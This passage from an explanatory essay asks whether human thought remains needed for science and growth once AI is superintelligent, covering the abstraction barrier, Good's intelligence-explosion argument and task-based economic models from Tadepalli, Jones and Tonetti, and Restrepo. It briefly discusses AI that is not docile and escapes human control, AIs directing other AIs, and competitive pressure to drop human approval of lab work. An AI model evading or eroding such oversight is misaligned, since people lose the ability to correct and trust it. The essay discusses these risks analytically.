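A more specific doubt is whether today's AI can form new basic concepts. It learns mainly from things people have written or made, which already divide the world into concepts such as force, gene or interest rate. Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, has proposed that such a system may only be able to recombine human concepts, though with superhuman speed and memory. Genewein and colleagues call this limit the abstraction barrier. They imagine a modern AI model trained on as much text as usual, but with no scientific knowledge from Newton's time or later. They think it highly improbable that the model could derive general relativity without calculus or the concepts of universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

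They also cite computer scientist Neil Lawrence, who argues that people are good at forming such concepts because they can take in and pass on information only slowly, so they have to compress what they know into general ideas. A machine that can transmit everything in full may have less need to do this.

In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, the sociologist Collins reaches a similar conclusion by studying how scientists work together. Collins argues that a language belongs to a group of people, and that scientists invent new terms together when they meet problems nobody foresaw. (LLMs, or large language models, are the systems behind chatbots.) In the 1980s some people claimed that the program BACON had rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but they had given it data that already fitted the laws, whereas Kepler had to work out which observations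 mattered. Collins accepts that machines can make discoveries, including some that people couldn't, when the rules and objects are already fixed, as in Go, protein folding and many mathematical problems.

By this argument, if only people could form new basic concepts, human thought would still be the limiting factor in fields that stalled without such concepts, however many problems machines solved in between.

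Genewein and colleagues treat the barrier as an open question and suggest two ways past it. Even if no single system could get beyond human concepts, a very large group of systems might still outperform groups of people. Systems could also learn directly from sensors and experiments, which might let them form their own concepts but would limit their learning to the pace of the experiments.

The example of the pre-Newtonian model is also less persuasive than it looks, because it is a guess about what a model would do and it compares one model with a whole civilization. No individual in 1600 could have reasoned their way to general relativity either. It took people three centuries of running experiments and reading one another's work. A fairer comparison would let a large group of AI systems run experiments and read one another's work too.

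Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test that starts much closer to the goal. The test is whether an AI with only the information Einstein had in the early 1900s could come up with general relativity. In 2025 Hassabis said the answer was clearly no.

Since then AI has settled well-known open problems in mathematics, which shows that it can go beyond what people already know, but not that it can go beyond their concepts. The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes between combining familiar ideas, exploring an existing way of thinking, and creating a new one. Genewein and colleagues put AI's achievements so far, including its proofs of new theorems, mostly in the first two groups. This classification is disputable, because solving a problem stated in familiar terms may still require an unfamiliar idea.

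### Good's argument to the last invention

If machines can get far ahead of people, it may seem that people would have nothing left to contribute. The best-known version of this inference is I. J. Good's argument about the last invention, which has six steps.

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
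3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion".
5. Human intelligence would fall far behind.
6. People would therefore never need to invent anything again, as long as the machine was docile and would explain to them how to control it.

The move from step 3 to step 4 is the least secure. A machine that designs better than any person may not be able to design something better than itself, and even if it can, the improvements may get smaller. If each generation is 50 percent better than the last, ten generations bring a 58-fold improvement. But if the first gain is 50 percent and each later gain is half the one before, the total improvement stays below 2.4-fold, no matter how many generations follow.

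The conclusion about inventions doesn't require an explosion, though. Inventing is an intellectual activity, so by step 1 the machine could already do it better than any person. People would only need enough machines, running cheaply enough, to do all the inventing they wanted.

Gizmodo notes that people who quote the passage almost always leave out the proviso in step 6. Without it, the conclusion doesn't follow, because people living with a machine that did not serve them might need many more inventions, starting with a way to control it. Good expected the machine to tell people how to control it, which helps only if they can trust its answer.

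Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, had already written that handing all the problems of science and technology to machines could lead to utopia or to extermination, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Human thought would then be essential for at least one task, setting that aim, though people might have to do it only once. Vinge thought that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits.

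Good's conclusion also leaves open whether people could still invent something useful, because it concerns only what they would *need* to invent. In 1962 Good predicted that human scientists "might have to take a back seat", but they could still notice mistakes in that role.

### Being better at every task

One reason a superior machine could still benefit from human help is that being better on average doesn't mean being better every time. Suppose a machine solves 95 out of every 100 problems and a person solves 80. If their failures are unrelated, the person will on average solve four of the five problems that defeat the machine, and together they will solve 99:

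share solved = 1 − (0.05 × 0.20) = 0.99

This works only if somebody can tell a right answer from a wrong one, as when a computer can check a proof. Otherwise they have to guess which answer to believe. When exactly one of the two is right, it is the machine in 19 cases out of 23, so the best policy is to always accept the machine's answer. The person then adds nothing, even though they know the answer to four problems that the machine got wrong.

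Copies of the same machine would be a poor substitute for the person, because they would tend to fail on the same problems. A machine with a different design might do as well as the person or better. The person would also contribute less as the machine improved. If the machine solved 999 of 1,000 problems, the same person would add less than one more solution on average.

People may also know things that machines don't. An editor's note to Good's 1962 essay suggests that, in some very difficult fields, human scientists might get clues from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language. The note's example, psychical research, is weak, but the idea is more plausible for subjects such as chronic pain or grief. Still, people can describe much of what they feel, so a superintelligence studying these subjects might need them more as informants than as fellow researchers.

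### Choosing aims and judging results

Some human contributions don't depend on skill. Genewein and colleagues write that people are needed for an ASI to produce results that people find worthwhile. They are referring to what people want, which can matter even if the machine is better than people at every step of getting it.

In economics, an agent acts on behalf of a principal. A human scientist could be the principal for a group of AI systems that were all better at science, and would choose the question, set the budget and decide what a result was worth. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) proposes markets and institutions in which human researchers and AI agents would negotiate over scarce resources such as funding and laboratory access. The paper notes that research outcomes are not all comparable with one another or reducible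 to economic value. A machine might forecast how many lives a vaccine would save and how many galaxies a telescope would find, but no forecast can determine how to weigh the lives against the galaxies.

Even so, Tomašev and colleagues write that the principals in such a system can be humans or AIs. An AI could direct other AIs and choose its own questions. Genewein and colleagues describe one possible aim for such a system, which is to take the actions it expects will most reduce its uncertainty about the world. A system with this aim would have plenty of research to do without instructions from people, though it might learn a great deal that no person cared about.

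People could keep choosing the aims themselves by building "oracles", systems that answer questions and have no goals of their own. Genewein and colleagues think this is possible in theory, but they expect pressure to build systems that do have their own goals, because human feedback is slow and expensive.

A machine could also learn to predict what people would choose. Suppose a system correctly predicts 98% of a research-funding committee's decisions and can tell which cases are doubtful. The committee could decide those cases and leave the rest to the system. Its members might even agree that the system applied their values more consistently than they did when tired. Their values would still determine what counted as a good decision, but the members would do very little thinking. Research can therefore depend on what people want without depending much on human thought.

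Predicting what people want is harder when they have not made up their minds. Someone deciding whether to have a child may have no settled preference for a machine to discover, and may form one only by thinking about it. The same is true of a country deciding how to treat animals. A machine might predict where the thinking would lead, but people could reasonably want to do that thinking themselves before anyone acts on the answer.

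### Consent, authority and responsibility

Predicting that someone would consent can't replace their consent. A surgeon who is certain that a patient would agree to an operation still doesn't have the patient's agreement. Tomašev and colleagues point out that randomized trials of new treatments need human volunteers, and volunteers have to agree to take part. Votes and promises also have to come from the person making them, so although a machine might vote more wisely than a citizen, its choice would not be the citizen's vote.

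People can delegate much of their authority, as patients do when they appoint someone to make medical decisions and shareholders do when they let directors run a company. The agent does the daily thinking, but the principal can take that authority back. To use that power well, the principal has to notice when something has gone wrong, which takes some thought but much less than making every decision.

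Institutions may also want a person to answer for the results. A court can fine people or send them to prison, and it is unclear what the equivalent would be for a machine. But someone can answer for a result without contributing to it. An engineer who signs off on a machine's bridge design without being able to check it can be sued if the bridge collapses, but the signature does not make the bridge safer.

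People can therefore be necessary either because the work would be worse without them or because a law, contract or custom requires them. To find out which applies, one can imagine dropping the requirement to include them. If the results would get worse, the work needed human ability, but if the same results would arrive sooner, only the rule made people necessary.

Consent, authority and responsibility mostly depend on rules, but they could still cause major delays, as the approval rule did in the imaginary laboratory. The people who made that rule could change it, whereas no change in the law could remove a shortage of ability.

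Rules also need someone to enforce them. Genewein and colleagues describe how rivalry between states tends to favor technologies that make a state more competitive, regardless of their effect on human welfare. A country whose laboratories wait for human approval may fall behind one whose laboratories don't, and may feel pressure to drop the requirement. People would be in a stronger position if they had an ability that machines lacked, because rivals who did without people would get worse results. Still, a rule can be worth keeping even if it slows the work, since people may care who makes a decision as well as how good it is.

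### Purpose when nobody needs the effort

People may also value thinking for its own sake. In Nautilus' *Science After Super Intelligence* (2026), Christopher Kempes and David Krakauer imagine aliens who land on Earth already knowing everything our scientists hope to discover. Scientists would still have to learn to communicate with the aliens, and might spend generations learning what the aliens knew. Kempes and Krakauer argue that science seeks understanding as well as useful results.

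If the purpose of science is human understanding, human thought remains the limiting factor almost by definition, because nobody can understand a theory on someone else's behalf. A superintelligence might be an excellent teacher, but its students would still have to think, which would limit how fast they learned. New medicines and machines could still arrive before people understood the science behind them.

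Kempes and Krakauer compare science with running. A very fast car could cover a marathon's distance in around 12 minutes, about ten times as fast as the record holder Sebastian Sawe, but nobody runs a marathon as a means of transport. They also describe how Swiss watchmakers survived the arrival of more accurate quartz watches by making increasingly elaborate mechanical ones, with some parts that serve only to show the watchmaker's skill.

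In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom imagines a world where technology has solved every practical problem. People would no longer need paid work, but they could turn to leisure. The larger change would be that much of what they do in their free time would also lose its practical purpose. People exercise to stay healthy and study to acquire knowledge, and a sufficiently advanced technology could give them the health or the knowledge without the effort. Even parents might find that a machine could look after their children better than they could.

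Bostrom thinks that life in such a world could still be very good. Pleasure and the appreciation of beauty don't depend on being useful. People could also take on aims that require their own effort, much as golfers use a club even though they could carry the ball to the hole. Other aims could come from their ties to one another. If a bride wants her sister to write a speech for the wedding, a better speech written by a machine won't satisfy her. The speech depends entirely on the sister's own thought, but only the people at the wedding need it.

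## Economic models in which the remaining human tasks hold everything back

If machines could do most intellectual tasks but still needed people for a few, those few might slow everything else or hardly matter, depending on how well more of one task can make up for less of another. Economists study this with task models, which treat production as a long list of tasks divided between people and machines.

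In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones treat AI as the latest stage of an automation process that began at least 200 years ago. In their model, machines do every task that someone has found a way to automate, people do the rest, and total output depends on all the tasks.

### Why endless output of one task is not enough

A common formula for combining tasks is:

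total = (x₁^((s−1)/s) + x₂^((s−1)/s) + …)^(s/(s−1))

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the outputs of the separate tasks, and s is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can substitute for another. When s is below one, the power (s−1)/s is negative, so a task's term shrinks toward zero as its output grows. Even if one task's output grows without limit, the other terms keep the total finite. If a task's output falls to zero, its term becomes infinite and the total falls to zero.

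When s is 0.5, total output is calculated in the same way as the average speed of a journey. A driver who covers half the distance at 60 kilometers an hour and the other half instantly averages 120. If the driver covered 90 percent of the distance instantly and the rest at 60, the average would rise to 600, but a driver who got permanently stuck on the last stretch would never arrive. When s is zero, the total equals the smallest of the outputs, as in the imaginary laboratory. When s is one or above, infinite output of a single task would make the total infinite.

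Economists call a task that caps total output in this way a weak link. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings turned brittle in the cold and leaked. Their failure destroyed the shuttle no matter how well its other parts worked. The accident partly inspired economist Michael Kremer's "O-ring" model of economic development, as Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) recounts.

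Weak links also explain what economists call Baumol's cost disease. Industries that improve quickly, such as farming, produce more cheaply and shrink as a share of the economy, while services that are hard to improve take up more of it. Growth then depends, as Aghion and colleagues put it, on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

In one of their examples, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. The share of tasks that people do falls toward zero, yet people keep earning about two-thirds of national income, because machines make everything else cheap while the human tasks stay expensive. If pay reflects what workers add, one percent more labor would then raise output by about two-thirds of a percent, so people would still be the limiting factor.

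### A ceiling on research

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies the task model to AI research. Older growth models add up researchers as if they were interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible. In a task model, adding more students could help with the tasks they can do but would still produce no progress on the others.

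Let L be the number of human researchers and a the share of research tasks that machines can do. If machine labor were unlimited, research output could still not exceed:

ceiling = L × (1 − a)^(−1/(1−s))

Tadepalli sets s at 0.61. When machines can do half the tasks, all the researchers can move to the other half, which doubles the number working on each task. The machines' half also stops holding back the total, which by itself multiplies output by almost three. Together these gains cap output at about six times L, the amount the researchers would produce without machines.

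In practice, machine labor is limited too. Suppose the machines have the capacity of 99 researchers for every human researcher. Tadepalli's formulas then give the following results, with output again in multiples of L.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Ceiling with unlimited machine labor | Output with 99 machine researchers per person | Gain from 1% more people | Output without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
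| 50% | 6 | 5.5 | 0.95% | 0 |
| 90% | 366 | 68 | 0.34% | 0 |
| 99% | 134,000 | 100 | 0.01% | 0 |

At 50 percent, output is already close to the ceiling, so more machines would add little and people are the limiting factor. At 99 percent, the ceiling is too far away to matter. There are enough people for the tasks that only they can do, and an additional person is worth no more than an additional machine researcher.

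The value of one more human researcher rises and then falls as machines take over more tasks. One more researcher adds about 5 times as much as in a world without machines when machines can do half the tasks, and about 23 times as much when they can do 90 percent. At 99 percent, the figure is back to one. Researchers' work could therefore become more valuable for years as automation advanced, then lose most of that gain as machines took over the last tenth of the tasks. Current demand for their work would give them little warning, as was the case for scribes in the 1460s.

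If machines could do 99.9 percent of the tasks, human researchers would still be needed but would be plentiful. A laboratory could lose nine of every ten of them and produce only 0.9 percent less, though losing all of them would reduce its output to zero.

That position need not last. If the number of machines grew to 10,000 per person but they could still do only 99 percent of the tasks, output would rise to about 7,800 times L, and one percent more people would add 0.16 percent instead of 0.01 percent. People become scarce again when the supply of machine labor grows faster than the range of tasks it can do. People remain so important in Aghion and colleagues' example because machines accumulate in this way.

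The ceiling also depends heavily on s. When machines can do 90 percent of the tasks, it is 10 times L if s is zero, 27 times L if s is 0.3, and about 760,000 times L if s is 0.83. Tadepalli considers values from zero to 0.83 and writes that no estimate of this elasticity exists. The figure of 0.61 comes from an economic model by the research group Epoch AI and is based on evidence about how easily machines replace labor in the economy as a whole.

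The zeros in the last column are an assumption. Tadepalli's model always leaves some tasks that only people can do, however advanced the machines become. It can therefore show how much such tasks would matter if they existed, but not whether they exist.

### Whether AI research could speed itself up

Tadepalli mainly asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any more computers or human researchers. New ideas get harder to find, so each round of progress must add enough research capacity to achieve the next, harder one. For that to happen, both efficiency and capability must grow fast enough. Efficiency is the amount of research that a given amount of computing yields on tasks machines can already do. Capability is the share of tasks they can do, which sets the upper limit on research output.

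Both need a return above one, meaning that doubling all the research done so far more than doubles both the machines' efficiency and the ceiling. Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, so each doubling of research would make AI about 2.1 times as efficient and raise the ceiling about elevenfold. The uncertainty is large, with 95 percent ranges of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability.

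In 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs, both conditions held 49 percent of the time. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration, because the data are too weak to support one. Only efficiency fell short in 37 percent of the simulations, only capability in 7 percent, and both in another 7 percent. When the acceleration failed, the usual cause was therefore too little machine labor, and the tasks left to people were seldom the only obstacle.

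That result depends on an indirect measure of how fast AI is automating the remaining human tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, tracks the length of tasks that AI models can complete with a 50 percent success rate, measured by how long the tasks take people. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli combined the trend with the spread of task lengths in METR's tests and concluded that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work still left to people.

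Only 15 of the tasks behind that 60 percent took people more than four hours, and none took more than 18.5. Fitting the same curve to all tasks longer than an hour cuts the figure to about 30 percent. METR's tasks also have automatic scoring and a clear scope, whereas much of research is working out what the task is. The human share may therefore be shrinking more slowly than Tadepalli's central estimate implies.

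Other omissions could change the answer in either direction. The model includes the computing power that runs AI researchers but not what their experiments use, which could be a serious obstacle in AI laboratories. It counts better-than-human judgment about which research to pursue only as higher efficiency, so it leaves out any acceleration that such judgment might cause. It also doesn't cover full automation of AI research, which some forecasters expect within a few years.

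### Seventy years of automation

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply a task model to the whole American economy, with s at 0.3. They imagine that after 1950 machines kept improving at their actual pace but never took over another task. At least 87 percent of productivity growth in private business between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. (Productivity here means output after allowing for the amount of labor and equipment behind it.)

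Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improve faster than people by at least 3.6 percentage points a year. They think a college graduate today would be "probably not much better" than one in 1950 at writing essays or inverting matrices without a computer. They also estimate that machines did about a third of tasks in 1950 and about four-fifths in 2023. If machines had taken on no new tasks after 1950, the two-thirds still done by people would have limited output, however good the machines became.

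The 87 percent figure is uncertain. It falls to 57 percent if s is 0.1 and rises to 134 percent if s is 0.5, in which case productivity would have declined. Jones and Tonetti estimated how many tasks machines did by asking ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken over each one in each decade. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap between machines and people shrinks from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and they give no figure for the lost growth in that case. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk they gave in February, put automation's share of past growth at "around half", though possibly on a different measure.

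Jones and Tonetti then simulate future growth under two main scenarios. Growth speeds up in both because automation produces ideas, and ideas produce more automation. If automation continues much as it has, annual growth in income per person rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040 and incomes become infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks must always have a human worker.

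Equations that predict infinite income have stopped describing anything real. Ord (2026) discusses similar models of AI improvement in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* and doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. Researchers generally expect something the model omits to dominate before then.

In the slower scenario, growth looks about the same for 75 years whether 3 percent of tasks stay human forever or machines eventually do everything. Growth is slow in those decades because people still do many tasks that machines will later take over, not because of a small core of tasks that machines can never do. A superintelligence that arrived in 2035 and could immediately do most of the tasks awaiting automation would therefore invalidate the scenario long before anyone found out whether such a core existed.

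The numbers have also changed between versions. An earlier draft by Jones and Tonetti put output in 2060 at 19 percent above its previous trend, while the March 2026 draft puts it at 13 percent. In May, slides by Jones (2026) showed slightly faster growth in the slow scenario and noticeably faster growth in the other, now called "Moore's Law Everywhere". The highest growth rate marked for that scenario rose from 9.6 to 13 percent. A July post on the blog Bayesian Investor, which discusses the newer version, dates the 13 percent growth rate to 2040 and gives the elasticity as 0.2.

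### Unlimited thought in a limited economy

Weak links can keep even extraordinary progress in some tasks from raising output much. Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if machines did everything software now does, with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by about 2 percent with s at 0.5 and by less with s at 0.3. Computers have followed this pattern. A chip today has 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s, yet the share of business income that goes to computers has fallen from 4.3 percent in the late 1990s to 3 percent.

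They then do the same for all the work a person could do remotely on a computer, which they put at a third of GDP. Infinite productivity in this work would raise GDP by only 18 percent. Conversable Economist reports a similar gain of 19 percent from an article by Jones, assuming that cognitive labor makes up half of all inputs. The formula gives that result when s is 0.2. With s at 0.75 and cognitive work at a third of GDP, output would more than triple.

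The calculation leaves out what the displaced workers would do next. If they all took up the remaining human work and did it as well as the people already doing it, the same formula with s at 0.3 would give a gain of about 48 percent, which is still modest for an economy with unlimited thought.

These figures are for an imagined economy in which machines supply endless cognitive work, so human thought is obsolete as an input to production. Physical work, equipment and everything else that machines have not made plentiful limit output. A forecast of slow growth is therefore not evidence that human thought stays important, and it is compatible with even the strong form of the claim about human thought.

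*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) describes thought as a weak link. People today have access to 100 million times as many transistors as people did in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times as productive. Computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. This explains well why computers did not make researchers unnecessary, but it is a weaker guide to superintelligence, which could choose hypotheses as well as test them.

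### Disputes over the elasticity, the pace and the list of tasks

Critics doubt that a low elasticity measured in the past will hold in the future. Coey (2025) argues that innovation itself changes how easily one thing can replace another. Video calls, for example, became a good substitute for some business trips that previously had none. *AI and Scale* (2026), a study of when companies replace workers with AI, projects a change in the opposite direction, with the elasticity dropping from above one to below one as AI replaces labor easily at first and less easily later. This elasticity is between workers and AI, not between tasks, so it doesn't settle the dispute, but it does suggest that a changing elasticity won't necessarily favor faster growth.

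Jones and Tonetti defend their low elasticity between tasks by citing a large body of research on how easily equipment replaces workers, including a review that puts the average elasticity at 0.3. They argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still, because businesses can replace workers partly by automating more tasks. The falling income share of computers also suggests a low elasticity. But all this evidence comes from machines that could do only a limited range of things, and a superintelligence would by definition not have that limit.

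Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, adds that Jones and Tonetti treat ideas as a single stock that improves machines at every task, but companies would have strong reasons to aim their research at whatever task was holding them back. They could also assign AI systems to that task as digital workers, a kind of labor that the model doesn't include and that could grow much faster than the human workforce. The model partly addresses the first point, because rising wages make it worthwhile to automate the tasks that people still do, but it has no way to direct research at a particular weak link. Coey concedes that such extensions are much easier to suggest than to build.

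Jones and Tonetti use a fixed list of tasks that have always needed doing, such as tilling the soil, and treat new technology as new ways to do them, such as replacing an ox and plow with a satellite-guided tractor. They also tried a version in which new products bring new tasks, and report that it was more complicated but made many of the same predictions. Bayesian Investor objects that growth may not depend on some of the tasks that seem hardest to automate.

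The same post's main disagreement is over the pace of automation. It forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, mainly because it forecasts that robots will match people at general physical work by around 2030. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to reflect much of what AI that learns across many tasks can do. In their fast scenario, automation speeds up, but only to the pace the computer industry has already achieved.

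Whether human thought remains scarce depends more on the pace of automation than on the elasticity. Once machines can do every intellectual task that production needs, a low elasticity no longer makes human thought scarce, though it may make other things scarcer. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that might stay human for several decades, which are helping a dementia patient through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sports. Most of these depend more on physical skill, presence or trust than on original ideas.

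Bayesian Investor accepts that weak links will still limit growth after 2030 but expects them to be things like energy, and rarely human labor. Patient care and sports might remain human without slowing the rest of the economy, a possibility that the economist Pascual Restrepo includes in his own model.

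## Economic models in which human work keeps a value but growth no longer needs it

In the task models of Tadepalli and of Jones and Tonetti, human labor limits output because machines can't yet do some tasks. *We Won’t be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) models an economy in which machines can do every task but compute is limited. People would still earn wages, on average higher than in a world without machines, but growth would no longer depend on their work.

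### Two premises

The first premise is that AGI arrives. Restrepo defines AGI as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of compute. This definition is broader than the usual one because it includes physical work, which computers would do by controlling machinery. It also includes work that seems to need a human touch. Restrepo imagines an AI therapist that has perfect knowledge of its patient, never tires and is available at any hour, and doubts that people would still insist on a human one. Enough compute can make up for whatever a machine lacks, though the amount needed may be too large to be worthwhile.

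The second premise is that compute grows without bound. Restrepo puts the combined capacity of the world's computers at about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 1980, 10¹⁸ in 2007 and 10²¹ today, and one estimate of the long-run potential is 10⁵⁴.

People and machines can both contribute to any task:

work done = hours of human work + (compute used ÷ α)

Here α is the compute needed to match one hour of human work. It varies by task, and the first premise implies that it is always finite.

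### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Restrepo calls a kind of work a bottleneck if the economy can grow forever only when the amount of that work, or the value of an extra unit of it, also grows without limit. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing while both stay bounded. Likely bottlenecks are producing energy, feeding people, advancing science and keeping a country secure. Restrepo's suggested examples of supplementary work are crafts, literature, hospitality, customer support, the courts and perhaps academic economics. People may value all of these but would not regard a smaller supply as a crisis.

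A task can be a bottleneck in this sense without being a weak link. Benzell and Fradkin discuss the paper in the podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, where Benzell takes bottlenecks to be tasks with an elasticity of substitution of one or less. Restrepo's written definition is broader. Suppose that total output is (√x₁ + √x₂)², which has an elasticity of two. Output can grow forever through x₁ alone, and production would continue even if x₂ ran out. But x₂ is still a bottleneck, because each additional unit of it adds more output as x₁ grows.

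### Why machines take over every bottleneck

People often argue that comparative advantage will always leave some work to humans. *AGI will not make labor worthless*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a skilled worker can't work on an assembly line and teach at a university at the same time, so it makes sense to hire someone less skilled for the assembly line. An AGI faces the same constraint, so one might expect machines to specialize in what they do best and leave the rest to people.

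Restrepo answers that compute keeps growing and the human workforce doesn't. Suppose machines did all the research and people did all the nursing. Research would expand enormously while nursing stood still. If nursing is a bottleneck, an extra hour of it would become more and more valuable, while the value of an extra unit of compute would not rise. Eventually, moving some compute from research to nursing would raise total output, even if machines were relatively bad at nursing.

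This is consistent with the theory of trade, which doesn't require both parties to specialize. When one country is far larger than the other, the large one makes both goods and only the small one specializes. In this comparison, people are the small country, and they would do whatever work saved the most compute, alongside machines doing the same work. Only supplementary work might remain entirely human, because an extra hour of it may never become valuable enough to justify using compute on it.

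### From a product to a sum

In a hypothetical economy, 100 workers do two tasks, calculation and nursing. Hourly output is the square root of the product of the amounts of calculation and nursing, so both tasks are bottlenecks. A machine needs one unit of compute to match an hour of human calculation and four units to match an hour of human nursing.

| What machines can do | Compute | Output | Hourly wage | Labor's share of income | Output without people |
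|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 50 | 0.50 | 100% | 0 |
| Calculation only | 10,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 50% | 0 |
| Both tasks | 10,000 | 2,600 | 1 | 3.8% | 2,500 |
| Both tasks | 1,000,000 | 250,100 | 1 | 0.04% | 250,000 |

In the second row, machines do the calculating and people do the nursing, so output is √(compute × workers). Because the formula multiplies compute by workers, output is zero without people, and one percent more workers raises it by half a percent.

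In the third row, machines can nurse too. Each hour that a person spends nursing now frees four units of compute for other uses, so the 100 workers are equivalent to 400 units of compute. Call the combined total T. The best plan spends half of T on each task, which gives T/2 hours of calculation and T/8 hours of nursing. Output is then √(T/2 × T/8) = T/4, or:

output = ¼ × (compute + 400)

The product has become a sum. Restrepo shows that this happens however the economy combines its tasks, as long as they are all bottlenecks and doubling all the inputs doubles output. The wage follows directly:

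wage = value of a unit of compute × compute saved by an hour of work = ¼ × 4 = 1

The nurse still earns something because compute is scarce, and a hospital would have to take four units from another use to replace the nurse. But the wage doesn't rise when the economy acquires a hundred times as much compute, because an hour of nursing still saves only four units. People who do supplementary work that machines have not taken over earn less than the value of the compute that would replace them, because if they earned more, it would be profitable to replace them.

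Wages in the table rise tenfold, then fall by four-fifths when machines learn the last task workers could move to. Restrepo expects such abrupt changes if progress depends mainly on new algorithms. If compute is the main constraint, businesses automate each task only when they can spare the compute, and total wages rise gradually. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, sees a temporary wage premium of this kind in construction, where workers on data centers earn about 32 percent more than those on other sites. A building boom could also explain that premium.

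### Labor's share of a growing total

Since wages stop rising while output keeps growing, labor's share of income shrinks toward zero. It can't exceed this fraction:

compute that people save ÷ (machine compute + compute that people save)

Restrepo uses estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, so eight billion brains would perform roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁸. If machines reached 10³⁰, people's share of the total would be at most about 0.01 to 1 percent.

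That point is a long way off, because 10³⁰ is a billion times today's compute, or about thirty doublings. By the same measure, all the world's computers today come to about a thousandth of a percent of its brains at most. (Lichtenberg gives 10¹⁸ as the figure for all human brains combined, but it is Restrepo's upper estimate for one.)

Restrepo's formula requires the compute needed to do a person's job, which estimates of the brain's computing power only roughly approximate. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, note that a simple computer adds two numbers in a single operation, while a brain probably uses the equivalent of billions. A machine that replaced a bookkeeper would not have to imitate a person's whole brain.

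Physical work may need far more compute than reasoning. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) cites estimates of 10¹¹ to 10¹³ operations for a language model to complete a reasoning task, and 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations per second for a robot to handle objects or navigate. Estimates of the brain's compute equivalent therefore probably overstate how much compute people save by thinking, but may be closer for manual work.

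### Science without a growing population

Restrepo then adds scientific work, which makes everything else more productive. Ideas get harder to find as knowledge advances, so in older models of this kind, where only people do research, long-run progress depends on population growth. Once machines can do every scientific task, human scientists join the same kind of sum as the nurses, and knowledge grows with compute:

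growth of knowledge = growth of compute ÷ β

growth of output = growth of compute × (1 + 1/β)

Here β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 2 and compute grows 20 percent a year, knowledge grows 10 percent and output 30 percent, even if the population shrinks. An economy with plenty of compute and little knowledge should at first devote an especially large share of its compute to science.

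Growth does not explode in this model, because Restrepo assumes that compute grows at a steady rate. Fradkin objects that nothing prevents an AI from building automated factories and tripling its own capacity in a week. If Fradkin is right, growth would be faster than Restrepo predicts but would depend even less on human scientists.

### "We would not be missed"

Restrepo concludes that "AGI does not render human skills obsolete; it revalues them." In the AGI economy, skills are worth only the compute they save, whereas today they are valuable because output depends on them. That makes human work helpful but not needed, which is the weak form of the claim about human thought. In the last row of the table, people add 100 units of output to the machines' 250,000. If they all stopped working, the economy would lose 0.04 percent of its output.

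The human contribution doesn't shrink in absolute terms, but it becomes an ever smaller share of the total. Restrepo writes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in the AGI world "we would not be missed." Governments could replace lost wages by taxing the owners of compute or treating compute as a public resource, but it would be harder to replace people's sense that others depend on their work.

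### Land, energy and other scarce inputs

Restrepo argues that AGI can't make workers as a group poorer than they would be without machines. If it did, some of them could set up a zone without AGI and produce as before. In the example, workers in such a zone would earn 0.50 an hour, so the wage outside it can't stay below that.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), responding to the paper in *Discussion*, argue that today's workers already live in a partly automated economy. This is the case in the second row of the table, and full automation could mean a large pay cut for these workers. Thompson and colleagues add that the owners of AI might become powerful enough to keep workers from receiving even what they contribute.

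Restrepo acknowledges that the argument also depends on compute and human skill being the only scarce inputs. A zone without AGI would have to outbid the machines for land, materials and energy. Benzell compares Restrepo's reasoning to the old idea that anyone can go into the forest, take some wood and make a knife, but a powerful AI might need the wood first.

Restrepo replies that AGI would help expand the supply of energy and usable land, and that even if it didn't, the total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise. Since people own the land, they would be better off collectively. But someone with only labor to sell might not share in that gain.

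Scarce materials could also slow growth. Thompson and colleagues mention rare earth minerals, which more compute or labor cannot readily produce. Output would then grow more slowly than compute, and more human thought would not speed it up.

### Wages below the cost of living

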